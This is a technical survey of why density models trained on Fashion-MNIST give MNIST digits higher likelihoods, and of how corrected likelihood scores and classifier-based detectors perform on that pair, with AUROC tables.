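bits(clothes) = H(clothes) + KL(clothes ‖ model)

H is the entropy, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the number of extra bits that the model needs because it doesn't match the data. A good clothing model should have a small KL for clothes and a larger one for digits. But the digits still get the higher likelihood if

H(clothes) − H(digits) > KL(digits ‖ model) − KL(clothes ‖ model)

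This repeats the previous section's comparison of the two Glow models, but uses each dataset's entropy instead of its score under the model trained on it. It gives the same explanation for why likelihood works when the datasets swap roles.

The inequality concerns averages, but Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to extend it to individual images. If a random digit's log-likelihood exceeds a random garment's by μ bits on average, with a standard deviation of σ, then the digit has the higher likelihood with a probability of at least 1 − σ²/μ². For Glow, the average difference was 882 bits. If σ were 200, for example, the digit would have the higher likelihood at least about 95% of the time, and the AUROC would be at most about 0.05.

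The decomposition is an identity that holds whenever both KL terms are finite, but it is uncertain how much of the gap is due to entropy. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem didn't measure the entropies, citing the difficulty of estimating them in high dimensions. A model's score gives only an upper bound on entropy: 1.262 bits per dimension for the digits, from Glow, and 2.78 for the clothes, from the full PixelCNN. The PixelCNN's lower figure suggests that part of Glow's 2.958 for clothes is misfit. Clothes very probably have the higher entropy, because they contain many more intermediate greys and textures, but nobody has shown by how much.

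Kim and Yoon (2026) tested the entropy account in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and added random noise to the SVHN images before scoring them. Noise raises a distribution's entropy by making it less predictable. The AUROC was low with a noise standard deviation of 0.001, but it approached 1 once the standard deviation passed about 0.01.

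A follow-up experiment replaced the images entirely with noise, with more noise for images that were less similar to the training set according to a separate pretrained network. Detection worked about as well. The flow never received the original images, so its likelihood depended on the amount of noise.

These experiments show that making OOD images less predictable can reverse the likelihood ranking on colour images. They don't isolate entropy as the cause, because noise also increases the equivalent of KL(digits ‖ model) for these images, a term that Kim and Yoon's proof drops from its lower bound. The local-feature explanation fits the result equally well, since noise breaks up the relations between neighbouring pixels, and a model that depends on local patterns would therefore give noisy images low likelihoods.

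### Intrinsic dimension

Kamkari and colleagues instead measure an image's simplicity by its local intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways the image can change slightly and remain within its family. A point on a circle has a local intrinsic dimension of 1, even though the circle lies in a two-dimensional plane, because the point can move only along the circle. They propose that digits have fewer ways to vary than clothes, and that this lets a model give digits a high density but almost no probability.

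In a version of their three-dimensional example, a model puts all but a millionth of its probability on a thin disc, which stands for clothes, and the rest on a needle, which stands for digits. The disc is about 1 unit wide in two directions and 10⁻⁸ units thick. The needle is 1 unit long and 10⁻⁸ units wide in the other two directions. Because the needle has a hundred-millionth of the disc's volume, the density at its centre is about 100 times the density at the disc's centre, even though only one sample in a million comes from the needle.

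This also explains why the reversal happens in only one direction. To give a high density to data that vary in *more* ways than the training set, a model would have to spread that density over a large volume. That would take a lot of probability, so the model would start generating such images.

Kamkari and colleagues estimated the dimension for a flow by counting the directions in which a small change to the flow's internal representation noticeably changes the image. They set the cut-off for "noticeably" using only training images. Their detector accepts an image only if both its likelihood and its estimated dimension are high enough. For models trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested on MNIST, it raised the AUROC from 0.073 to 0.951 for a flow and from 0.240 to 0.912 for a diffusion model. Digits had higher likelihoods than clothes but lower estimated dimensions, as they should if the explanation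 is correct. With the datasets reversed, the flow's AUROC was already 1.000 and did not change.

These scores somewhat overstate how well the detector would work in practice. It has two thresholds, and the AUROC is based on the best results that any combination of them can achieve. Choosing that combination requires information about the digits that a real detector wouldn't have.

The results also can't show that dimension is the right measure of simplicity, because correcting the same flow's likelihood with an ordinary image compressor gave 0.939, which is nearly as good. Whatever makes digits low-dimensional probably also makes them easy to compress.

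### Errors that training can't see

Zhang and colleagues blame the models. If the true clothing distribution never produces a handwritten digit, digits have a true density of zero, and any positive likelihood a model assigns them is an error. With a perfect model, likelihood alone would therefore separate digits from clothes without error.

A small error in the model can cause such a large reversal. In their example, the true distribution assigns equal probability to a million images, and the OOD set contains 10,000 others. A model that moves 1% of its probability to the OOD images gives each of them slightly more than it gives a training image. Its average log-likelihood on the training distribution drops only from −13.8155 to −13.8255. With 100 OOD images, the model needs to move only about 0.01% of its probability, and the average drops to −13.8156.

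The total probability that a clothing model assigns to digits is extremely small. Nalisnick and colleagues' clothing model used about 1,437 bits for an average digit, which corresponds to a probability of 2⁻¹⁴³⁷. Their digit model used about 989 bits, so there are at most roughly 2⁹⁸⁹ typical digit images. Multiplying this count by the probability of an average digit gives a total of about 2⁻⁴⁴⁸, or 10⁻¹³⁵. This is a rough estimate, but it explains why the clothing model never generates digits. It also explains why training on 60,000 images wouldn't correct the error, since correcting it would raise the average likelihood of the clothes by too little to measure.

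The training objective makes such errors likely. Maximum likelihood heavily penalizes a model that gives almost no probability to a training image, but does little to stop it from assigning some probability elsewhere. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) illustrates this with a single Gaussian fitted to data it can't describe properly. The best fit has a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, so its density is highest at 0, although a value of 0 is very unusual in the data. The same would happen with data in two clusters, one on each side of 0.

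Kamkari and colleagues found that a flow trained on clothes gives much lower likelihoods to the clothes it generates than to digits. In most of their experiments, generated images also had much lower likelihoods than real test images. If a model matched the real distribution, its samples and the test images would have the same average likelihood, so the mismatch suggests that these flows misplace much more than a tiny fraction of their probability.

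### Would a perfect model solve the problem?

Le Lan and Dinh argued in 2020 that even a perfect density model doesn't guarantee good detection, because density depends on how we represent the data. For example, values spread evenly between 0 and 1 all have a density of 1. If we squeeze the lower half into the range from 0 to 0.1 and stretch the upper half to cover 0.1 to 1, the density becomes 5 in the lower range and about 0.56 in the upper one. The rescaling loses no information and the model is still perfect, but a detector would now rate the lower values as more familiar. Using a different brightness scale for an image could change its ranking in the same way.

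Zhang and colleagues reply that rescaling can't turn a density of zero into a positive one. If digits are impossible under the true clothing distribution, they remain impossible in every representation, and a perfect model would still reject them. Both arguments are correct, so the disagreement is about whether the clothing distribution includes digits. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment can settle this, but they think it very unlikely that digits are included. That seems right for this pair of datasets, because product photographers have no reason to produce images of handwritten digits.

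PixelCNNs give another reason to doubt that representation explains the failure here. A PixelCNN assigns probabilities to a finite set of images instead of densities to points in a continuous space, so relabelling the grey values doesn't change the probability of any image. Yet PixelCNNs trained on clothes also assign higher likelihoods to digits than to clothes.

### Which explanations can be true together?

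Most of these explanations can be true together because they answer different questions. Digits are simpler than clothes, with lower variance, entropy and intrinsic dimension, which explains why the reversal doesn't also occur when the datasets are swapped. Local patterns shared by digits and clothes explain why the probability that the model assigns outside its training distribution goes to digits rather than random pixels. Estimation error explains why training doesn't remove that probability.

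Supporters and critics of the typical-set explanation disagree about whether digits belong to the true distribution of clothes. The explanation implies that they do, in a region with high density but little total probability, so even a perfect model would fail. If digits lie outside the distribution, the failure comes from the model. The two views are compatible if the typical-set argument applies only to the model's distribution, since a faulty model can put digits in such a region. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept part of the criticism. If clothes and digits didn't overlap and the model were perfect, KL(digits ‖ model) would be infinite and the digits would have zero likelihood. That doesn't happen, so they conclude that poor fit may be part of the problem.

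Zhang and colleagues describe a model that generates good images but gives too much density to a small region outside the data. Kamkari and colleagues propose almost exactly the same thing, so it isn't clear that the two accounts conflict. Kamkari and colleagues think they do, because the flow gives low likelihoods even to images it generated itself.

The simplicity of digits doesn't make the reversal inevitable, either. Zhang and colleagues report that Kirichenko and colleagues successfully trained a flow to give chosen OOD images low densities. Zhang and colleagues did the same with a PixelCNN++, and its likelihood for in-distribution images stayed high. Such training doesn't change the entropy of either dataset. The networks can therefore fit their training data well and still reject the OOD images, but ordinary maximum-likelihood training doesn't produce such a model.

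## How well do corrected density scores separate the pair, and what do they correct?

Most attempts to fix the failure keep the ordinary density model and change the score computed from it. Several of these corrected scores reach an AUROC above 0.99 on this pair, where plain likelihood often gets about 0.1. They correct for something that raises the likelihood of digits, such as their black background or simplicity. Such a correction could greatly improve detection of MNIST without improving detection of other unfamiliar images.

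### The likelihood ratio

Ren and colleagues first found the problem in DNA. Their model's likelihood for a fragment depended heavily on its share of the bases G and C, so a fragment from an unfamiliar bacterium could score well for that reason alone. They found a similar problem in images with the share of pixels that are exactly zero. This share had a correlation of 0.85 with the log-likelihood, so it accounts for about 72% of the variance.

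The correlation also appears within each dataset, where differences between digits and clothes can't explain it. The images with the highest likelihoods were mostly sandals among the clothes and mostly 1s among the digits, and both leave much of the frame black.

The correction treats every pixel as either background or "semantic", meaning that it belongs to a pattern specific to the training data. If the two groups are independent, the log-likelihood splits into two terms:

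log p(x) = log p(x_B) + log p(x_S)

Only the second term should count, but nobody has labelled the pixels. Ren and colleagues therefore use another model to cancel the first term:

1. Train a PixelCNN++ on the clothes.
2. Make altered copies of the training images. Each pixel has a probability μ of being replaced by a random grey value, and μ was 0.3 in most runs.
3. Train a "background model" with the same architecture on the altered copies, with an optional penalty on large weights.
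4. Subtract the background model's log-likelihood from the first model's, and flag images with a low result.

The noise destroys the shapes of the garments but leaves general statistics, such as the large black areas. Writing p₀ for the background model, the score is

LLR(x) = [log p(x_B) − log p₀(x_B)] + [log p(x_S) − log p₀(x_S)]

The method assumes that both models predict the background equally well, which makes the first bracket vanish. It also assumes that the model trained on clean images gives garment patterns much more probability than the background model does, which makes the second bracket large for clothes. The detector adds up the differences at all 784 pixels, so it does not have to separate background pixels from garment pixels.

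Over ten runs, the average AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994, and the average FPR80 fell from 1.000 to 0.001. The paper's figures show a single model, with AUROCs of 0.091 and 0.996. Without the penalty on large weights, the average AUROC was 0.973, with a standard error of 0.031 instead of 0.001, so the penalty mainly makes the runs more consistent.

The digits' ratios clustered around 0, while most of the clothes' ratios were positive. The clean model uses about 1,290 bits to encode an average digit, and since the digits' ratios are near 0, the background model must use roughly the same number. For most garments, the background model uses more bits than the clean model. Plain shirts and bags got the highest ratios, and striped dresses and sandals with high straps got the lowest, so a strict threshold would reject unusual clothes first.

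The first assumption can't be exactly right, though. If 30% of the training pixels are random, a perfect background model gives a black pixel in a black area a probability of only about 0.70, which is a negative log-probability of 0.51 bits. The clean model can give the same pixel a probability of almost 1, or close to 0 bits. Each predictable black pixel therefore adds about half a bit to the ratio, and an all-black image would gain about 400 bits and look familiar. Digits have more black pixels than clothes, so this error raises their ratio more. On this pair, the differences in the other pixels outweigh the error, but the background doesn't fully cancel.

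### Subtracting the compressed size

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) argue in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* that the bias towards black backgrounds is only one case of a wider bias towards simple images. They averaged the pixels of random-noise images over larger and larger blocks and scored the results with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. The likelihood rose steadily as the blocks grew, although nothing else about the images changed.

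To measure complexity they used lossless image compressors, which produce smaller files for simpler images. For density models trained on clothes, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood across their datasets was between −0.75 and −0.78. Their corrected score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) / d − L(x)

where d is the number of pixel values and L(x) is the compressed size in bits divided by d. A high score means unfamiliar.

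This is also a likelihood ratio, with the compressor in place of the background model. A code of n bits corresponds to a probability of 2^−n, so a compressor acts as a density model for images in general. If S is positive, the general-purpose compressor encodes the image in fewer bits than the model trained on clothes would, which is evidence that the image isn't clothing. The method needs no second round of training, and its only setting is the choice of compressor.

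The choice of compressor can determine whether the correction works. Suppose a flow uses 2.9 bits per dimension for a garment and 1.8 for a digit, and a compressor uses 3.9 and 1.6. Subtracting the compressor's bits from the flow's gives scores of −1.0 for the garment and 0.2 for the digit, so the detector flags the digit. If another compressor uses 3.9 and 2.9, the scores are −1.0 and −1.1, and the digit again looks more familiar than the garment. The correction works only if the bit count drops more from garments to digits under the compressor than under the density model.

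The table gives the AUROC on this pair for three compressors. Choi and colleagues tested two of them again with their own models.

| Compressor | Glow (Serrà and colleagues) | PixelCNN++ (Serrà and colleagues) | Glow (Choi and colleagues) | Variational autoencoder (Choi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLIF | 0.997 | 0.967 | – | – |
| PNG | 0.841 | 0.821 | 0.922 | 0.934 |
| JPEG2000 | 0.493 | 0.687 | 0.616 | 0.449 |

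FLIF was the newest of the three compressors and almost always produced the smallest files. Serrà and colleagues saw little difference between the compressors except in "a few isolated cases", which they left for later work. This pair is one of those cases. They tested models trained on Fashion-MNIST against eleven OOD sets, and MNIST was the only one on which any compressor scored below 0.997.

These numbers may be slightly too high because their in-distribution scores come from training images rather than test images. When they treated unseen CIFAR-10 images as the OOD set for a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the corrected score gave an AUROC of 0.618, where 0.5 would mean no separation. The effect is probably smaller for Fashion-MNIST, since Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow model did almost as well on unseen Fashion-MNIST images as on its training images.

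### How much would a much cruder rule achieve?

Serrà and colleagues also scored images by compressed size alone, but published those figures only for CIFAR-10. Treating large files as unfamiliar gave an AUROC of 0.077 against SVHN. Reversing the rule would give 0.923, not far below the 0.950 that the full score reached with Glow and FLIF. Serrà and colleagues describe the results for Fashion-MNIST as qualitatively similar, so a compressor alone would probably also separate Fashion-MNIST from MNIST well, provided someone had already decided to treat simpler images as unfamiliar.

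Reversing the sign of the score also works with plain likelihood. It raises the result for Ren and colleagues' PixelCNN++ from 0.089 to 0.911, and gives 0.839 for Choi and colleagues' variational autoencoder and 0.927 for Kamkari and colleagues' flow.

The reversed likelihood is unsuitable as a practical detector because it flags inputs with high likelihood as unfamiliar. With the variational autoencoder, it would accept random noise and handwritten Omniglot characters as clothing. Still, a serious correction ought to beat it by a clear margin, and some don't. When Choi and colleagues applied the likelihood ratio to their variational autoencoder, they got 0.844, against 0.839 for the reversed likelihood. Kamkari and colleagues' dimension-based detector reached 0.951 with the flow, against 0.927 for the reversed likelihood.

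### Other density-based detectors

WAIC is an ensemble score that subtracts the variance of the models' log-likelihoods from their average. Ren and colleagues measured it at 0.221, while the 0.766 in later tables comes from Hyunsun Choi, Eric Jang and Alexander Alemi, who proposed the method in 2018.

In Ren and colleagues' experiment, digits had an average lead of about 1,000 bits, or 700 nats. Cancelling that lead would require the variance across models to be about 700 higher for digits than for clothes. If the variance on clothes were zero, a standard deviation of only 26 nats on digits would be enough. The result therefore depends on how much the trained models happen to differ, which may be why the two groups' figures are so far apart.

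In *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) change the model instead of the score. Flows and variational autoencoders usually relate images to a single Gaussian distribution, called the prior. Images of clothes form separate clusters, such as trousers and sneakers, and a smooth mapping from one Gaussian to several clusters tends to leave regions of high density between them. Kamoi and Kobayashi replace the single Gaussian with a mixture, assign each cluster of training images to its own component, and place the components far apart.

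In models trained on just trousers and sneakers, with a two-component prior, the average negative log-likelihood of digits rose from 1,648 to 2,822 for a variational autoencoder and from 1,372 to 2,680 for Glow, and histograms show that the digits had lower likelihoods than the clothes. The simplicity of each cluster doesn't explain the rise, because models with an ordinary prior trained on sneakers alone still gave digits a negative log-likelihood of about 1,580 to 1,600.

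Much of the penalty comes from the distance the designer chooses between the components. Glow's two components were 100 standard deviations apart, so an image halfway between them is 50 from each centre and loses 50²/2 = 1,250 nats. If the reported figures are in nats, that is close to the measured rise.

The improvement was smaller with four classes of clothes. Kamoi and Kobayashi didn't train on all ten because that would require many clusters, and they say the effect is especially limited for Glow on more complex data. They report likelihoods rather than an AUROC for the full test, so their method can't be ranked against the others.

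*Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses the slope of the log-density (called the "score" in this literature) instead of the log-density itself. The method trains a network to estimate how the log-density changes with each pixel after noise is added at ten different strengths. For each test image, it records the size of the slope at each strength and checks whether those ten numbers resemble the ones from the training images.

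The smallest noise level alone did not separate digits from clothes. Combining all ten levels gave an AUROC of 0.826 when the ten numbers were modelled with a mixture of Gaussians, 0.821 with a normalizing flow, and 0.693 with a nearest-neighbour method. The paper used its default settings and suggests that tuning might help. The same defaults gave between 0.955 and 0.991 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, so this greyscale pair was harder for the method than the colour pair.

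Choi and colleagues developed a detector called ROSE, which estimates how much a trained density model would have to change to accommodate a new image. It computes the gradient g of the image's log-likelihood with respect to the model's weights, layer by layer, and scores each layer as

gᵀ F⁻¹ g

The matrix F is the average of ggᵀ over training images, so the score gives less weight to directions in which the training images also produce large gradients. ROSE then standardises each layer's value against the training images and takes the largest result. With a variational autoencoder, ROSE scored 0.995 on this pair, and between 0.988 and 0.997 across different network widths. With Glow, it scored only 0.562.

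A related method, likelihood regret, refits a variational autoencoder's parameters for each test image and measures how much the likelihood improves. It reached 0.964 in their tests. It also processed only about 2.5 images a second, compared with 110 for ROSE, on a model trained on CIFAR-10.

Kamkari and colleagues' dimension-based detector reached 0.912 with a diffusion model. Plain likelihood scores range from 0.240 to 0.784 across diffusion models, so the size of the gain may differ with another model. Havtorn and colleagues got a perfect score with a hierarchical variational autoencoder, but they trained it on digits, so their result isn't evidence about this failure.

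### Can other researchers reproduce the likelihood ratio?

*Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports a failed attempt to reproduce the 0.994, but the failure is hard to interpret. The paper doesn't give the scores it obtained, identify a cause, or conclude whether the published figure is valid. The failure could come from a small difference in settings or from a serious problem.

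The lower scores that Choi and colleagues got are inconclusive, because their different density models could explain the gap. They also found that methods based on altered images need careful tuning of the amount of alteration. A direct check would be to train PixelCNN++ models again with the original settings and report every run.

The evidence for the complexity score is mixed. Choi and colleagues got higher results with PNG than the original paper did, and both groups found that JPEG2000 does badly. But Choi and colleagues didn't test FLIF, which produced the result near 1.

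### Where do the best scores stand?

The highest recent figure comes from *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025), which stops training Glow early. After 50 of 250 passes through Fashion-MNIST, the detector scored 0.9991 on MNIST, 0.9936 on KMNIST and 1.0000 on Omniglot. The paper finds that partly trained models usually detect OOD images better than fully trained ones, even though the fully trained ones generate better images.

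Two things limit the comparison with older scores. The paper evaluates both single images and batches of five, and a batch is easier to classify because its images all come from the same source. The best stopping point was 50 passes when training on clothes and 80 when training on digits, so a user would need a way to choose it without seeing the OOD images.

The other top scores are 0.997 for Glow with FLIF, 0.995 for ROSE with a variational autoencoder, and 0.994 for the likelihood ratio with PixelCNN++. These differences are too small to rank the methods, given how much the results change with the density model. Scores on this pair have had little room to improve since 2019.

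Recent work on density models has often used other benchmarks. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) compares a new goodness-of-fit test with plain likelihood and two other scores on colour images. Plain likelihood still works on these images when the training set is the simpler one and still fails when it is the more complex one. The new test did better overall than all three alternatives.

### Do the corrections make a detector more general?

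A correction that only removes the advantage of black or simple images should help on MNIST and do little, or even harm, on other OOD sets. Choi and colleagues provide the best test because they applied several scores to the same models trained on Fashion-MNIST and used many OOD sets. The table gives the AUROCs. "VAE" means variational autoencoder, "ratio" means the likelihood ratio, and "PNG" means the complexity score computed with the PNG compressor.

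| OOD set | VAE, plain | VAE, ratio | VAE, PNG | VAE, ROSE | Glow, ratio | Glow, PNG | Glow, ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.161 | 0.844 | 0.934 | 0.995 | 0.850 | 0.922 | 0.562 |
| KMNIST | 0.626 | 0.968 | 0.636 | 0.997 | 0.930 | 0.496 | 0.518 |
| NotMNIST | 0.980 | 0.950 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.542 | 0.896 |
| Omniglot | 1.000 | 0.869 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.869 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
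| CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.899 | 0.999 | 0.974 | 0.772 | 0.976 |
| SVHN | 0.999 | 0.624 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.147 | 0.718 | 0.951 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.443 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Constant images | 0.953 | 0.647 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.005 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Mixture of ten sets | 0.869 | 0.873 | 0.874 | 0.999 | 0.704 | 0.811 | 0.885 |

The mixture contains 1,000 images from each of the eight sets above and from two more sets of photographs. With the variational autoencoder, plain likelihood scored 0.869 on the mixture. The likelihood ratio and the complexity score had raised the MNIST result by about 0.7, but they raised the mixture result by no more than 0.005. The ratio did much worse than plain likelihood on SVHN and constant images, and the complexity score failed on random noise, which plain likelihood detects perfectly.

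The ratio does especially badly on constant images with Glow, scoring them as more familiar than nearly all of the clothes. An all-background image should have a ratio near 0, like the digits, and the detector should flag it. The half-bit error described above could explain this result, since a model trained on noisy images predicts smooth areas less confidently than one trained on clean images.

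MNIST scores were a poor basis for choosing among the Glow detectors, because the two that scored highest on MNIST scored lowest on the mixture. On MNIST, the complexity score with PNG came first (0.922), followed by the likelihood ratio (0.850), the complexity score with JPEG2000 (0.616) and ROSE (0.562). On the mixture, ROSE came first (0.885), followed by JPEG2000 (0.846), PNG (0.811) and the likelihood ratio (0.704).

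These results come from Choi and colleagues' own runs of rival methods, in a paper that promotes ROSE. The original authors might have found better settings. However, Ren and colleagues' own tuning supports the results, since no setting they tried scored above 0.798 on the NotMNIST letters.

Ren and colleagues' main answer to the worry is that the ratio wasn't built for black backgrounds. They designed it for DNA, and it improved detection both there and on colour images. But it corrects only for statistics that survive the random alterations, and these may not be the misleading ones.

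Serrà and colleagues report near-perfect scores on the ten other OOD sets they tested with models trained on Fashion-MNIST, but those sets were easy. All of them except Omniglot contain colour, which the models had never seen because each training image was a greyscale garment copied into three identical channels. Choi and colleagues' results for PNG with Glow, such as 0.496 on KMNIST, are a better guide to how the score handles unfamiliar greyscale images.

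ROSE with the variational autoencoder is the strongest counterexample to the worry, because it scored at least 0.995 on every set in the table and doesn't measure background or complexity directly. With Glow, ROSE failed on both MNIST and KMNIST, so its generality depends on the density model as well as the score.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues more broadly that density models aren't a principled solution to OOD detection. In one experiment, Gaussian mixtures fitted to an image classifier's internal features get steadily better at detection as their fit is deliberately made worse. If a model that describes the training data better can be a worse detector, a correction may work because it happens to suit the OOD set.

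In *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026) argue that the likelihood ratio, WAIC, the complexity score and likelihood regret are all limited because they reduce an image to one or a few numbers based on its total likelihood. Their alternative uses a probabilistic circuit, a density model built from many smaller distributions over groups of pixels, and keeps a separate likelihood for each selected part. It compares the batch average of these likelihoods with the average the model predicts, so it can detect that a batch comes from a different source but doesn't judge single images.

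## How well do classifier-based detectors do on the pair?

Classifier-based detectors mostly reach AUROCs between about 0.73 and 0.97 on this pair. Much of the variation depends on whether the score uses the network's class probabilities or its internal features.

### Scores from class probabilities

A classifier first converts an image into a list of numbers, its features. The last layer combines the features into one number per class, z₁ to z₁₀, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities:

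pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The two simplest scores are the top probability, max pₖ, and the entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ. Two inputs can have the same top probability but different entropies. If the network splits its probability evenly between shirt and T-shirt, the top probability is 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69 nats. If it gives 0.5 to bag and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine classes, the top probability is still 0.5 but the entropy is 1.79 nats. Entropy can therefore distinguish confusion between two similar garments from uncertainty spread over all ten classes.

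Ren and colleagues got similar AUROCs with the top probability (0.734) and the entropy (0.746), both with standard errors of nearly 0.03. ODIN, which Liang and colleagues proposed in 2017, divides the logits by a constant and slightly alters the image before scoring it, and it reached 0.752. At a threshold that accepted 80% of the clothes, the top probability also accepted 51% of the digits.

Class probabilities always add up to 1, so the network has no output for "none of these classes". The top probability can also rise as an image moves away from the training data. If the z values for three classes are 2, 1 and 0, the top probability is 0.67. An unfamiliar image whose features have the same proportions but are twice as large would get 4, 2 and 0 (ignoring the constants in the last layer), raising the top probability to 0.87.

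Averaging the predictions of several networks improves detection, but the gain soon levels off. Ren and colleagues' ensembles scored 0.839 with five networks, 0.851 with ten and 0.857 with twenty. An ensemble can flag an image as unfamiliar only if its networks' predictions differ or are individually uncertain. Van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrate a likely reason for the limited gain with a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, one for each class. Their networks all learned nearly the same border between the classes, so the ensemble was uncertain only along that border and confident even far from the data.

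Ren and colleagues also trained the classifier on clothing images with randomly replaced pixels. Adding an eleventh class for these altered images raised the AUROC to 0.877. Training it to give all ten classes equal probability on them raised the AUROC to 0.904. A two-way classifier for clean and altered images got only 0.455, slightly worse than chance, probably because it learned to recognise random noise, which digits don't contain.

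### Scores from features

The Mahalanobis score skips the class probabilities and uses the features directly. If f(x) is the image's feature vector, and class c has mean features μ_c and covariance matrix Σ_c, the score is

M(x) = min over c of √[(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)]

Suppose a class has a standard deviation of 2 in one feature and 0.5 in another, and the two features are uncorrelated. A point that differs from the class mean by 2 in only the first feature is at a Mahalanobis distance of 1. If it differs by 2 in only the second, the distance is 4. The Euclidean distance is 2 in both cases.

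With the Mahalanobis score, Ren and colleagues got 0.942, and the share of digits accepted at the same 80% threshold fell from 51% to 9%. The score needed no tuning on a validation OOD set. They computed both this score and the top probability from the same type of small network, so the network's features must contain a good deal of information about whether an image is unfamiliar that its class probabilities lose.

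### How DUQ works

DUQ, the detector of van Amersfoort and colleagues, builds distance into the classifier itself. It has no softmax layer. Each class has a centroid e_c, a list of n numbers (256 for Fashion-MNIST), and a matrix W_c that converts the image's features into a list of the same length. The network then computes a kernel value for each class:

K_c = exp( −‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²) )

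K_c is 1 when the converted features equal the centroid and approaches 0 as they move away from it. The length scale σ sets how quickly K_c falls. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used σ = 0.1, the value that gave the highest classification accuracy. With this σ, K_c is 0.61 if the features typically differ from the centroid by 0.1 per coordinate, 0.14 if they differ by 0.2, and 0.01 if they differ by 0.3.

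The network predicts the class with the highest kernel value and uses that value as the detector score. Unlike softmax probabilities, the ten kernel values don't have to add up to 1, so an image far from every centroid can get a low value for all ten classes.

Training pushes the kernel value of the correct class towards 1 and the others towards 0. It also moves each centroid slowly towards the features of its class. After each batch, the running average keeps 99.9% of its old value and takes 0.1% from the new images. Earlier networks of this kind were hard to train, partly because their centroids were unstable. DUQ classified 92.4% of Fashion-MNIST images correctly, the same as a softmax network with the same architecture.

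### Feature collapse

Distance can flag a digit only if the digit's features differ from those of clothes, and training a classifier doesn't guarantee this. The network has to keep whatever helps it tell a coat from a dress, but it can discard everything else, including what makes a digit unfamiliar. For example, a network that only had to separate trousers from sneakers might record only whether the object is taller than it is wide. A handwritten 1 would then have the same features as a pair of trousers, and no score computed from those features could flag it. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call this *feature collapse*.

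They give a small example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that both follow a standard normal distribution. The label depends only on the sign of x₁, apart from a little noise, so the best classifier ignores x₂. It therefore treats (1, 1000) the same as (1, 0), even though 1000 is far outside the training data. Whether that is a mistake depends on what x₂ means, which the labels don't show. A doctor would want to know about x₂ if it were a medical measurement, but the classifier would be right to ignore it if it were the temperature on a distant planet.

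To discourage collapse, DUQ adds a gradient penalty to its training objective:

λ × [ ‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1 ]²

The gradient ∇ₓ measures how much the sum of the ten kernel values changes when each pixel changes slightly, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the squared length of the gradient is 1, and it grows if the network is either too sensitive to the pixels or not sensitive enough. A one-sided version that penalises only excessive sensitivity would be zero for a network whose output didn't depend on the image. On the two crescents, the one-sided version left the network confident in some areas far from the data, but the two-sided version didn't.

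The two-sided penalty still can't rule out collapse. The sum of the kernel values is a single number, so its gradient at any image points in one direction in a 784-dimensional space. A network could satisfy the penalty by responding to changes in that direction and ignoring small changes in the other 783. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty doesn't constrain directions at right angles to the gradient, and they call their explanation of why it works speculative.

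### The penalty adds little on this pair

Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained DUQ five times at each of seven penalty strengths (λ). They chose λ using the NotMNIST letters. The ± figures are standard deviations over the five runs.

| Penalty strength λ | Accuracy on clothes | AUROC, NotMNIST | AUROC, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.4% | 0.933 ± 0.009 | 0.948 ± 0.004 |
| 0.05 | 92.4% | 0.946 ± 0.018 | 0.955 ± 0.007 |
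| 0.1 | 92.4% | 0.938 ± 0.002 | 0.948 ± 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 92.2% | 0.945 ± 0.019 | 0.944 ± 0.011 |
| 0.3 | 92.2% | 0.944 ± 0.013 | 0.941 ± 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 92.0% | 0.946 ± 0.014 | 0.932 ± 0.009 |
| 1.0 | 91.9% | 0.945 ± 0.018 | 0.934 ± 0.006 |

The best setting improved the MNIST result by 0.007, which is no larger than the standard deviation across its runs. With five runs per setting, the standard error of the difference is about 0.004, so the improvement could easily be chance, especially as this was the best of six non-zero settings. Penalties of 0.2 or more gave lower averages than no penalty. AUROC on the letters was also a poor way to choose the penalty strength. It was the same at λ = 0.05 and λ = 0.5, although AUROC on MNIST was 0.023 lower at λ = 0.5.

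A softmax network with the same architecture scored 0.843. DUQ without the penalty scored 0.948, so 0.105 of DUQ's total gain of 0.112 came from replacing the softmax layer with distances to centroids. The penalty accounts for the remaining 0.007 and makes training much slower. One pass through the training data took 27 seconds without it and 103 seconds with it, almost as long as training an ensemble of five softmax networks. (The penalty seems more useful on colour images, where it raised DUQ's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.861 to 0.927.)

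Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, also tested DUQ, with a simpler network. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a penalty strength of 0 worked best in the range they tried, 0 to 0.5. That alone is weak evidence against the penalty, because they chose the strength by classification loss, not detection. But they also trained DUQ on upright MNIST digits, rotated the test digits by up to 180 degrees, and checked whether its uncertainty was higher for the digits it misclassified. With stronger penalties, uncertainty tended to be worse at separating misclassified digits from correctly classified ones (correlation −0.83). They suspect the problem is tying the features to distances between pixel values, which are a poor measure of how similar two images are.

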